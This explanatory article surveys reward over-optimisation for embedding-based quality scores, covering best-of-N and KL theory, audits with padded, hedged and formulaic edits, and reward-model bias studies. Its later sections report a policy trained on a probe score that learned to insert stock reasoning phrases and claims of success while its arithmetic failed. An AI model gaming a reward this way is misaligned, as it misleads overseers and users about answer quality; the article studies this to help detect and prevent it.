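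How a team fits the direction determines u. Each step of gradient training adds a weighted sum of training embeddings to a linear head, so it never changes the part of the head at right angles to them. If the head starts with random weights, that part stays random. Ridge regression sets it to zero, which removes u but also means that the score doesn't change with anything new in those directions. That is safe only if nothing new there matters to readers. Real embeddings rarely lie exactly in a subspace, but they may vary very little in some directions, and a few hundred labels then give only a rough estimate of the weights there.

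Yu and colleagues also analyse best-of-N selection in this model for normally distributed embeddings. Let ρ be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true reward. Selecting by the learned reward achieves a fixed fraction, 1/√(1 + ρ²), of the gain from selecting by the true reward. If the two standard deviations are equal, the fraction is 71%. The worked model with k = 0 is another example, with ρ = 0.6/0.8 and a fraction of 80%. The gain keeps growing with N, roughly as √(2 ln N).

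An error outside the familiar subspace is therefore enough to waste part of the selection, but quality falls only if the unfamiliar features also make the answer worse for the reader. Their experiments suggest that this often happens. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them with a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Two other reward models also showed a rise and a fall on GSM8K. Accuracy was measured by counting correct final answers, so the decline does not depend on another model's ratings.

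### What limits a linear score

A linear score has no maximum unless something outside the formula limits the embedding. Moving an embedding a distance t in the direction of w raises the score by t‖w‖, however far along w the embedding already lies. But true quality levels off. Once an answer has given the boiling point and the reason for it, little is left to improve.

Optimisation can only reach embeddings that the encoder produces from actual texts. With a maximum length there are finitely many such texts, so one of them has the highest score, but there are too many to check. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) puts the number of possible token sequences in its search at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. The highest-scoring text also lies at the edge of the set of reachable embeddings, because a linear function reaches its maximum over a bounded set at the boundary. *Revisiting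 Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a related result by Karwowski and colleagues (2024) for reinforcement learning, in which the best policies for the learned and true rewards diverge once optimisation reaches a boundary of the possible behaviours where the two rewards disagree.

Normalisation sets a second limit on the score. If a team scales every embedding to length one, as Armstrong and colleagues did, w · e cannot exceed ‖w‖, and it reaches that value only when the embedding points exactly along w. This limit may be far above the score of any answer a reader would want, because the embedding must also represent the topic, the language and the wording within the same fixed length. At a cosine similarity of 0.9 with w, the quality direction takes up 81% of the squared length and leaves 19% for everything else, so text with such an embedding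 would probably be very strange.

The third limit is the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues give the policy that maximises average score minus β times the divergence:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(S(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is the original policy. The formula multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, which is called exponential tilting. Gans (2026) also treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as tilting in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, and argues that it can amplify the errors of a misaligned reward.

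In the worked model, tilting raises the average score from 0 to 1/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The divergence is 1/(2β²), measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The average true value peaks at 0.39 when β = 0.45, where the divergence is about 2.5 nats. If the team halves β to 0.225, the average score doubles, but the average true value falls back to −0.5, where it was before tilting. The team therefore cannot find a suitable β from the score alone.

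### How far best-of-N selection moves the policy

Best-of-N selection has no β, and N sets the limit instead. For a randomly chosen answer, let F be the share of the original policy's answers that score lower. F is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N answers has a given F with density N·F^(N−1), because the other N − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected answers, and ln F averages −1/N among them. This gives the formula that Wahi cites:

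KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

If several answers can tie for the highest score, the divergence is smaller, so in general the formula is an upper bound. Applied to the worked model, selection gives these averages:

| N | KL divergence in nats | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
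| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 4.86 | −0.70 |

The best choice of N here is between 50 and 60. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of N, the gain shrinks slowly past that point, and a team that samples 1,000 answers still keeps most of it. A real score may peak much earlier or not at all.

### Over-optimisation curves in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured such curves systematically. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against those, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

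R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is not the weight of the penalty). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain disappears entirely when d is e times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning improved answers less than best-of-N selection did, and also over-optimised less. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but the gap between the learned score and the gold score was about the same. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the learned score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so in that setup the penalty worked no better than stopping early.

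The curves describe one family of models, and the gold model relies on shortcuts of its own, so later studies have tested how far the curves generalise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The same formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models with a tighter limit on divergence, relied more on simple features such as length.

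Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They suppose that the qualities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that the gain in true quality cannot exceed either of two ceilings:

σ√(2K) and σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first ceiling applies even to a perfect scorer. The second exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm.

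The theory predicts a plateau instead of a fall because Aouad and colleagues construct a scorer that gives each answer its expected quality given the data. Among answers chosen by such a scorer, the average score equals the average true quality, so one can't rise while the other falls. In the worked model, this would mean ranking answers by 0.8s − 0.32 − 0.18s² instead of s. To do this, a team would need to know how true value behaves at high scores, which it can't learn from its data.

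Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and smaller models, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), as scorers. Each scorer ranked up to 8,192 candidate answers (N) for each of 128 prompts, and they recorded the highest gold score reached at any N. With the smallest scorer, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log M for 99.0% and M itself for 57.1%. The first two are too close to tell apart, though √log M had a clearer advantage with the larger scorers. In either case, the peak rises slowly with more comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%.

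The exact numbers may not apply to a quality direction, because the theory treats answers as unrelated, whereas a direction uses each label to score every similar answer. Aouad and colleagues also used no human judgements and trained no policy. It is more likely that the qualitative finding applies, and that a score fitted to a few hundred labels supports less optimisation than one fitted to hundreds of thousands.

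### When a small divergence hides a large error

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to answers that the score rates reliably. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails for some kinds of error. They write the score as true utility plus an error, and ask how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

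Suppose a score's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ when x is large. The original policy then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A new policy that does so once in 100 answers raises the average score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 answers gains at least as much with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. If the error were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of 50 nats.

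Kwa and colleagues show that when the score's error is heavy-tailed, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If true utility is light-tailed, such a small divergence barely changes its average, so the new policy is hardly better than the starting one. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Under slightly stronger assumptions, keeping only the answers that score above a very high threshold has the same result, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence. The proof shows that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training would usually find them.

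By contrast, if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that utility has no upper bound.

They then tested two open reward models. One scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, scored both random sequences and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked mostly normally distributed, though one case with random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling scored unusually high. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have diverged from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gained less than 0.03 in reward. This is evidence against heavy tails, though a better search might find more extreme sequences.

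A score on embeddings of length one has an upper bound, so it cannot produce the unlimited gains in the proof. But even when the error has light tails, true utility can rise and then fall as the score is optimised. Kwa and colleagues think that Gao and colleagues saw a fall because the error depended on true utility, with the features that earned undeserved reward also making answers worse. The same is true in the worked model, where the error is light-tailed but b both inflates the score and reduces the true value.

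Selecting for very high scores can fail even when the score's error averages zero at every level of utility. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers with a utility between −1 and 1 receive a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all other answers are scored without error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors, so as the score threshold for selection rises, the average utility of the selected answers returns to zero, the same as with no selection. Checking that a score is unbiased for good, mediocre and bad answers therefore does not ensure that extreme selection will improve utility.

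## Testing the score with padded, hedged and formulaic answers before training

A team can look for shortcuts before optimising by taking answers of known quality, changing one property of each, and scoring them again. If the score rises although the answer is no better, the same change could raise the score during optimisation.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a related test in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. They added synthetic errors to translations, summaries and other generated texts and checked whether each metric's score fell accordingly. MAUVE, a metric built on the language model GPT-2, was insensitive to errors at the beginning or in the middle of a text. Because the errors made the texts worse, a metric failed if its score stayed the same. Most of the edits below leave an answer no better than before, so the failure to look for is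 a rise in the score.

### Comparing an edit with the quality gap

The test uses an audit set, a fixed collection of answers kept for evaluating the score.

1. Choose questions that played no part in fitting the direction. For each one, find a right answer and a wrong answer of similar length and style, ideally written by the policy that the team plans to optimise.
2. Score both answers and average the difference over all the questions. This average is the quality gap.
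3. Make one edit to a copy of each answer. Someone should read a sample to confirm that the edit did what it was meant to do and nothing else.
4. Score the edited copies and average the change.
5. Divide the change by the quality gap, and count how often an edited wrong answer outscores the unedited right one.

For a linear score, the change is

w · (e(x, edited answer) − e(x, original answer))

The constant b cancels out. The division in step 5 is needed because the score's units are arbitrary. Multiplying w by ten multiplies every change by ten without affecting any ranking, so a rise of 0.2 means little until the team knows how far apart right and wrong answers usually are.

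The scores in this table are invented. They are averages over 200 questions, and each right answer contains one justified caveat.

| Edit | Right answers | Wrong answers | Change in wrong answers as a share of the gap | Edited wrong answer beats unedited right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | – | 12% |
| Off-topic text added | 0.58 | 0.18 | −5% | 11% |
| Sentences repeated | 0.62 | 0.22 | +5% | 13% |
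| On-topic but unneeded text added | 0.72 | 0.36 | +40% | 24% |
| "I'm not entirely sure" added | 0.50 | 0.14 | −15% | 9% |
| Justified caveat removed | 0.68 | – | – | – |
| Headings and numbered steps added | 0.70 | 0.40 | +50% | 28% |
| Unneeded text and headings together | 0.80 | 0.64 | +110% | 55% |

This score resists padding with off-topic or repeated text, but adding on-topic text or changing the layout raises it. Neither of these two edits alone raises the average wrong answer to the level of the right one. Together they raise it to 0.64, and the wrong answer then scores higher than the right one more often than not. Their separate effects add up to 90% of the original gap between the wrong and right answers, while their joint effect is 110%. Such differences can occur because the encoder is not linear, so a team has to test combinations as well as single edits.

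The hedging rows show that cautious wording lowers the score whether or not the caution is warranted. Adding doubt to right answers lowers their score by 0.10, which would look like a pass on its own, but adding doubt to wrong answers, where doubt is warranted, also lowers theirs. Removing a justified caveat from right answers raises their score by a fifth of the gap.

There is no natural threshold for an acceptable change in the score. An edit is a bigger problem if a policy can repeat it. A stock opening fits into an answer only once, but padding can go on for pages. Padding that raises the score by 5% of the gap is a small problem if the effect stops there, but a large one if every further paragraph adds another 5%.

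### Edits for each kind of shortcut

Padding should be tested with three separate edits, because a score that doesn't rise with one kind can still rise with another. Irrelevant padding is taken from answers to unrelated questions. Repeated padding copies or rephrases sentences from the answer itself. On-topic padding is harder to prepare, because it has to be about the subject without helping to answer the question, like a paragraph on pressure cookers added to an answer that gives the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres. Each kind should be tried at several lengths, from a quarter to twice the length of the original answer, and at the beginning, middle and end. Padding at the end needs particular attention if the score is computed from the last token's embedding.

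One hedging edit puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer that is not in doubt, or lists alternatives beside it. The other deletes words such as "generally" or "in most cases" where the exceptions are real. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which caveats are justified. When the hedge only expresses doubt, a sound scorer should rank the plain right answer highest, followed by the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer, according to *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026).

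To test for formulaic structure, the team adds a stock opening such as "Let me analyze this step by step", numbers the existing sentences as steps, or puts a heading above each paragraph. A short program can make these edits without changing the original wording. The team should use answers that don't benefit from the edits, such as a two-sentence explanation.

### Keeping an edit to one property

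The aim is to build matched pairs of answers to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, in only one property. Restating sentences or adding new on-topic text usually requires a language model, which tends to change other properties too.

Some example pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) show how hard this is to avoid. In one, an answer about exercise becomes a numbered list, and "improved mood" also changes to "Mood elevation". In another, the wordier version adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of the hormone cortisol. If the score rises on the second pair, the added information may be the reason, so the pair is a poor test of padding.

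Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. Suppose a plain answer full of typing errors scores 0.50. A language model turns it into a numbered list and corrects the errors along the way, and the list scores 0.68. A direct comparison would credit the list format with 0.18. The model then turns the list back into prose. This second version has no typing errors either, and it scores 0.58. The fair comparison is between the two rewrites, which puts the effect of the format at 0.10. The other 0.08 came from the corrections. (The scores are invented, but Reber and colleagues did observe that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors, whatever property it has been told to change.)

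The method gives the right average if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the property under test. Both assumptions are plausible for layout but less so for padding, because a model asked to lengthen an answer may add facts that it does not add when asked to shorten one. It is probably safer to pad an answer by inserting prepared text and leaving the rest unchanged.

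Reber and colleagues also distinguish the effect of adding a property to answers that lack it from the effect of removing it from answers that have it. The two can differ substantially, so a team that has only tried adding hedges doesn't know how the score will change when a policy stops using them.

Even a clean edit needs a human comparison, because people may prefer the edited version too. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 pairs for each of five properties. Their skew rate is the share of pairs in which a scorer prefers the edited answer, and their miscalibration rate is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. Across their tests, scorers preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. People mostly preferred it too, so the reward models among those scorers had a miscalibration rate of only about 15% for structure, the lowest for any property.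 The reward models' miscalibration rate was above 50% for jargon and for vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

People can prefer lists for the same superficial reasons as a scorer, so a scorer's preference for lists may not help a reader who acts on the answer, even if it matches the human votes. The four reward models probably learned this preference from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the cases where only one answer was structured. The trained models favoured structure more strongly than that on the edited pairs.

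### How scorers respond to padding

Reward models can be biased towards long answers or against them. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a right answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184) and a wordier version of the right answer (477). An older model from OpenAssistant did no better than chance when choosing between the first two, but picked the right answer much more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, showed the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one.

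The older model's accuracy went up when the right answers were padded. A team that pads only right answers could mistake this increase for an improvement, so the wrong answers need padding too.

He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, tested a different kind of embedding score. Their metric has no fitted quality direction and needs no labels. It splits an answer into sentences, embeds each one, and measures how much new ground the sentences cover in directions related to the question. Each sentence i has an embedding z_i and a relevance weight w_i, which is its cosine similarity to the question, or zero if the similarity is negative or very small. The metric starts from a matrix J₀ and adds a term for each sentence:

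J = J₀ + Σ (w_i/σ²) z_i z_iᵀ

score = ½ ln(det J / det J₀)

The determinant grows most when a sentence's embedding points in a direction that earlier sentences have not covered. With unit-length embeddings and the default settings, a sentence with relevance 0.5 adds 0.55 to the score the first time it appears, 0.26 the second time and 0.17 the third.

The metric does well as a measurement. It agreed with human preferences on 84.0% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, compared with 81.9% for the best of six judge models. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of user votes, it agreed on 65.8%, close to the judges' results.

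For the padding test, He and colleagues took 100 prompts with answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They added irrelevant text from answers to other prompts, sentences repeated from the same answer, or new text, filtered for relevance, from other answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change in score when the added text was twice as long as the original answer.

| Encoder | Irrelevant text | Repeated text | New on-topic text |
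|---|---|---|---|
| Potion-2M | 0.19% | 1.77% | 103.78% |
| MiniLM-23M | 0.48% | 2.45% | 105.07% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 1.19% | 0.75% | 122.46% |

Adding irrelevant or repeated text hardly changed the score, but adding new on-topic text roughly doubled it. Much shorter on-topic additions, a quarter as long as the answer, still raised the score by 24–25% with all three encoders.

Repeated text raised the score less than the formula predicts. For an answer made of sentences like the one above, each in a new direction, including every sentence twice should raise the score by nearly half. In the test, adding repeated text as long as the answer itself raised the score by between 0.5% and 2.1%. This may be because the software drops exact duplicates before scoring. If so, the test doesn't show how much a policy could gain by repeating itself in different words.

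He and colleagues prove that the score never falls when an answer gains a sentence, because each term added to J is zero or positive. They also say that the metric does not measure factual accuracy. Even so, when they replaced the correct name in a statement with a wrong one, such as another city for the capital of Germany, the default encoder gave the true version the higher score in about 66% of pairs, and in up to 93% with other relevance settings. But the false version can still score above zero. An answer that gives the boiling point correctly and then adds ten relevant but false sentences about altitude would therefore usually outscore the correct sentence alone.

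Judging from the formula and the padding test, a team that maximised this score would probably get long, on-topic answers containing both true and false statements. He and colleagues propose the metric for comparing models and monitoring conversations, and they did not optimise anything against it. Their conclusion that the score does not merely measure length is sound, since length alone earned almost nothing. But this does not show whether the reader needed the new text, and unneeded on-topic text is the easiest kind of padding for a language model to produce.

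### Two opposite biases about hedging

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for editing reward models and RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 matched pairs of answers covering 13 patterns that might fool a reward model, such as invented sources and missing steps in an argument. In total, 784 pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Two lawyers drafted or revised the questions and sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to introduce one fault while keeping its length and structure. Three law students then reviewed every pair. The faulty answers were on average 1% longer than the sound ones, so length can explain little of the result. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of answers that fail to follow instructions.

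Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models, all with linear heads, on 967 of the pairs. The sound answer scored higher in an average of 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, depending on the model.

Two of the patterns concern hedging. In one, the faulty answer drops justified qualifiers such as "likely" or "generally" and presents its conclusion as certain. In the other, it gives legal disclaimers instead of answering the question. The table shows how often each model preferred the sound answer.

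| Reward model | All 13 patterns | Justified hedges removed | Disclaimers in place of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | 98.6% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | 92.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 71.0% | 57.1% | 98.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 62.9% | 95.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 67.5% | 71.4% | 82.9% |
| InternLM2-reward-1.8B | 70.0% | 74.3% | 64.3% |
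| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 82.8% | 75.7% | 80.0% |
| InternLM2-reward-20B | 79.9% | 77.1% | 80.0% |

GRM-Llama-3.2-3B favoured the overconfident answer in nearly four pairs out of five, so training on its scores would tend to reward a policy for dropping caveats that a client needs. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B leaned the same way, favouring the hedged answer in 40.0% of pairs. But each hedge-removal figure comes from only 70 pairs, and a model that ignored hedges could score anywhere between about 38% and 62% by chance, so the evidence against FsfairX is much weaker.

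In the last two columns, the four models that did worst when justified hedges were removed did best at rejecting disclaimers. A general leaning in each model for or against cautious wording would explain this, but the evidence is only suggestive because there are just eight models, several of them from the same families. Still, a good result on one hedging edit is a poor reason to skip the other.

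Fein and colleagues found that all five models they tested were biased against answers that expressed doubt. When the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. They also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it included the hedge. In another test, each model scored answers that ended with a label of low, medium or high confidence. The label that scored highest was only weakly related to whether the answer was correct, with a Spearman correlation of 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the worst.

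Both studies tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B. In one, it scored answers lower when they opened with a statement of doubt. In the other, it scored the properly hedged legal answer higher in 71.4% of pairs. The studies differ in subject and wording, and either could explain the different results. A team therefore can't predict from a model's name or average accuracy whether it will appear biased against hedging on the team's own questions.

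The preference for vague answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found is a bias in the other direction. Their vague answers make broad claims that are hard to prove wrong. Vagueness differs from hedging, which qualifies a claim instead of blurring it, but both let an answer avoid commitment. Depending on the scorer, optimisation could therefore produce answers that sound too certain or answers that hardly commit to anything. To know which to expect, the team has to measure the direction of the bias in its own score, using both hedging edits.

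### How much a pass is worth

Passing the test shows only that the score withstood the edits tried, on the answers tried. Even if none of 300 edited wrong answers outscores its right counterpart, the true failure rate could be 1%, because a test of that size would miss a 1% rate about one time in twenty. Best-of-N selection from a large pool could then still find a wrong answer that outscores the right one.

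Testing more pairs reduces the uncertainty about the edits on the list but provides no information about other edits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their 13 patterns cannot cover every real failure. The easiest gap to close is combinations of edits. Six edits can be combined in 63 ways, counting each edit alone, and a program can apply most of these combinations automatically. The team can then examine the largest score increases one by one instead of relying on the average.

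The choice of answers to edit matters as much as the choice of edits, because the encoder may embed the same heading or caveat differently when the surrounding text is unlike the audit set. A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one, because it gives the team an actual answer whose score rose without the answer getting better.

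## Choosing between selecting answers by the score and training on it

A team that has fitted and tested a quality score still has to decide how much influence to give it. From least to most influence, the team can use the score only to pick among answers from an unchanged policy, use it alongside another reward to affect which answers the policy learns from, or make it the only reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy tried all three with one score in their Countdown project, and the results ranged from a clear gain to a collapse.

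Each Countdown puzzle gives three or four small numbers and a target. The model must reason in writing and then give an equation that uses every number once and equals the target. A short program checks the equation exactly, so the answer's true quality is always known. The program gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if it finds no equation.

Yeung and Ramaswamy took a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B already fine-tuned on this task and trained it for 100 steps on the checker's score. Their method, RLOO, samples several attempts at each puzzle and makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average of the others. They then fitted a logistic regression to the new model's hidden state in layer 16, at the token that ends the reasoning. On 406 puzzles outside the training data, this probe had an AUROC of 0.98, which means it scored a random correct attempt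 above a random wrong one 98% of the time.

### Selecting with the score

When the probe picked the best of 16 attempts, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%, a smaller gain than one might expect from its AUROC of 0.98. That AUROC compares attempts at different puzzles, so the probe does well on it partly by telling easy puzzles from hard ones. For selection, the probe has to rank attempts at the same puzzle, where its AUROC averaged 0.93. The gain is also limited because no selector can help when all 16 attempts are wrong.

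Two variants apply a threshold to the score. In the first, the model tries up to 16 times, stopping when an attempt scores above 0.95. This gave 67.5% accuracy with an average of 6.3 attempts, which saved about 60% of the computation. In the second, the model gives no answer when the score is low. It answered about half the puzzles and got 98.0% of those right. Selection also worked with the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the highest-scoring of 16 attempts was 8.6 percentage points more accurate than a single attempt.

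Guo, Wu and Yu (2025), in *Reward Inside the Model*, tested selection with a similar scorer, called ELHSR, on more models and tasks. ELHSR uses the hidden states from every layer at every token. For each token t, a linear formula gives a reward r_t and a gate g_t, which a logistic function keeps between 0 and 1. The score is the weighted average

R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

The gates weight some tokens more heavily than others, so the score is not strictly linear. ELHSR has at most about 300,000 parameters, while the reward models in the comparison have billions. For each task, Guo and colleagues trained it on 6,000 questions with eight attempts each.

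The table shows accuracy on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems, when different scorers chose among attempts by Ministral-8B. A single attempt was correct 56.6% of the time.

| Scorer | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELHSR | 75.2% | 75.8% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-Llama3.1-8B | 65.6% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Starling-7B | 56.4% | 48.6% | 42.8% |
| Eurus-7B | 48.4% | 34.6% | 27.2% |
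| Eurus-7B after fine-tuning on this kind of data | 70.8% | 71.6% | 70.8% |

Selecting answers by score can lower accuracy with some scorers. Selecting with Eurus-7B, an ordinary reward model, cut accuracy to less than half that of a single attempt, and accuracy fell further as the pool of answers grew. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned Eurus-7B on the same datasets and model-written solutions from their experiments, and most of the problem disappeared. A scorer fitted to the policy's own answers is therefore a much better selector than its general reputation might suggest, and one fitted to other data may be much worse. ELHSR was fitted to the policy's answers from the start, which accounts for some of its lead over the reward models that were not.

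On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 47.2% with one attempt to 62.6% when ELHSR chose from 64. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell from 54.6% at 16 attempts to 53.6% at 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 500 questions. Guo and colleagues tested ELHSR only for selecting answers and left reinforcement learning to future work.

### Training on the score alone

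Yeung and Ramaswamy next used the probe's score as the only reward in two training runs of 100 steps each. One run started from the checker-trained model, whose attempts had supplied the probe's training data, and the other from the earlier fine-tuned model. The checker still scored the attempts, but its scores did not affect training.

| Step | Probe score, from checker-trained model | Checker score | Probe score, from fine-tuned model | Checker score |
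|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the checker columns as accuracy, which would mean that accuracy fell from 57% to 32% in one run and from 30% to 17% in the other. The figures look more like average checker scores, which include 0.1 for every readable wrong equation. If so, the true accuracy was even lower. A separate evaluation supports this reading. After training, the model's first answer was correct 23.6% of the time in the first run and 7.3% in the second, compared with 55.0% and 29.0% for the starting models.

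The first run looked harmless for about 30 steps. The second went wrong almost at once, probably because the probe fit that model's attempts less well from the start. The KL penalty did little to stop either run. Its weight was 0.001, so the divergence of 0.54 at the end of the second run reduced the policy's reward by about 0.0005, while the probe's score had risen by 0.52.

### What the policy learned to write

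To find out how the score had risen, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrasing in the reasoning, including "let me", "step by step", "therefore", numbered steps, and claims of success such as "this works". They compared 8,000 attempts from each of two models, one trained on the checker and one on the probe. Both had started from the same fine-tuned model.

| | Trained on the checker | Trained on the probe |
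|---|---|---|
| Attempts with at least three kinds of marker | 15% | 100% |
| Wrong attempts with at least three kinds | 13% | 100% |
| Average number of kinds | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Correlation between markers and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Correct attempts | 61% | 8% |

Among the attempts used to fit the probe, correct ones tended to contain more markers, so giving the markers weight made the probe more accurate. Best-of-16 selection preserves this relationship because the attempts still come from the unchanged policy. Reinforcement learning destroyed it because the policy could add markers without doing the arithmetic. Once every attempt contained them, the markers no longer helped to tell correct attempts from incorrect ones, but they probably still raised the score.

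Some of the fall in correlation is automatic, because if every attempt has at least three kinds of marker, less variation is left to correlate with anything. The fall in accuracy is better evidence. In one puzzle, which asked for 25 from the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68, the probe-trained model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses each number once but equals 84.

The exploit was easier because the probe read the hidden state at the token that ends the reasoning. That token comes before the answer, so nothing in the final equation could lower the score. Reading the hidden state after the whole answer would avoid this weakness, though stock phrases could still raise the score. The edit test from the previous section would measure how much these phrases contribute.

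### Designs that keep an exact checker

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried giving the score a limited part in training. Their first design multiplies the two scores:

reward = probe score × checker score

A wrong equation gets a reward of at most 0.1, however high its probe score, while a correct one with a probe score of 0.6 gets 0.6. The policy therefore gains little from polishing wrong answers. It can still gain from using stock phrases in correct answers, because a correct answer that scores 0.9 on the probe gets a higher reward than one that scores 0.6.

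Accuracy did not collapse after 100 training steps from the fine-tuned model. The first answer was correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for training on the checker alone, but the difference was not statistically significant when Yeung and Ramaswamy counted only one attempt per puzzle (p ≈ 0.18).

The second design uses the probe as a filter. The policy makes eight attempts at each puzzle, and the update uses only the four with the highest probe scores. The checker still supplies the reward for those four. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, again not clearly different from the accuracy after training on the checker alone.

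The filter also halved the average number of answers the model gave per attempt, from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret this as the model learning to commit early, but the change is hard to interpret. Their appendix traces the repeated answers to a mismatch in how the evaluation software recognised the end of a text. An average below one also means that at least 9% of attempts contained no answer.

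They propose a third design but have not compared it with ordinary training. In RLOO, the update for attempt i depends on its advantage, which is its reward r_i minus the average reward of the other attempts. The design subtracts the average probe score v_j of the other attempts instead:

A_i = r_i − mean of v_j over all j ≠ i

The amount subtracted does not depend on what attempt i contains, so a high probe score does not increase that attempt's reward. The probe can make training less noisy but cannot change its objective. This design is the safest of the three but also the most limited, because the policy still learns only what the checker rewards.

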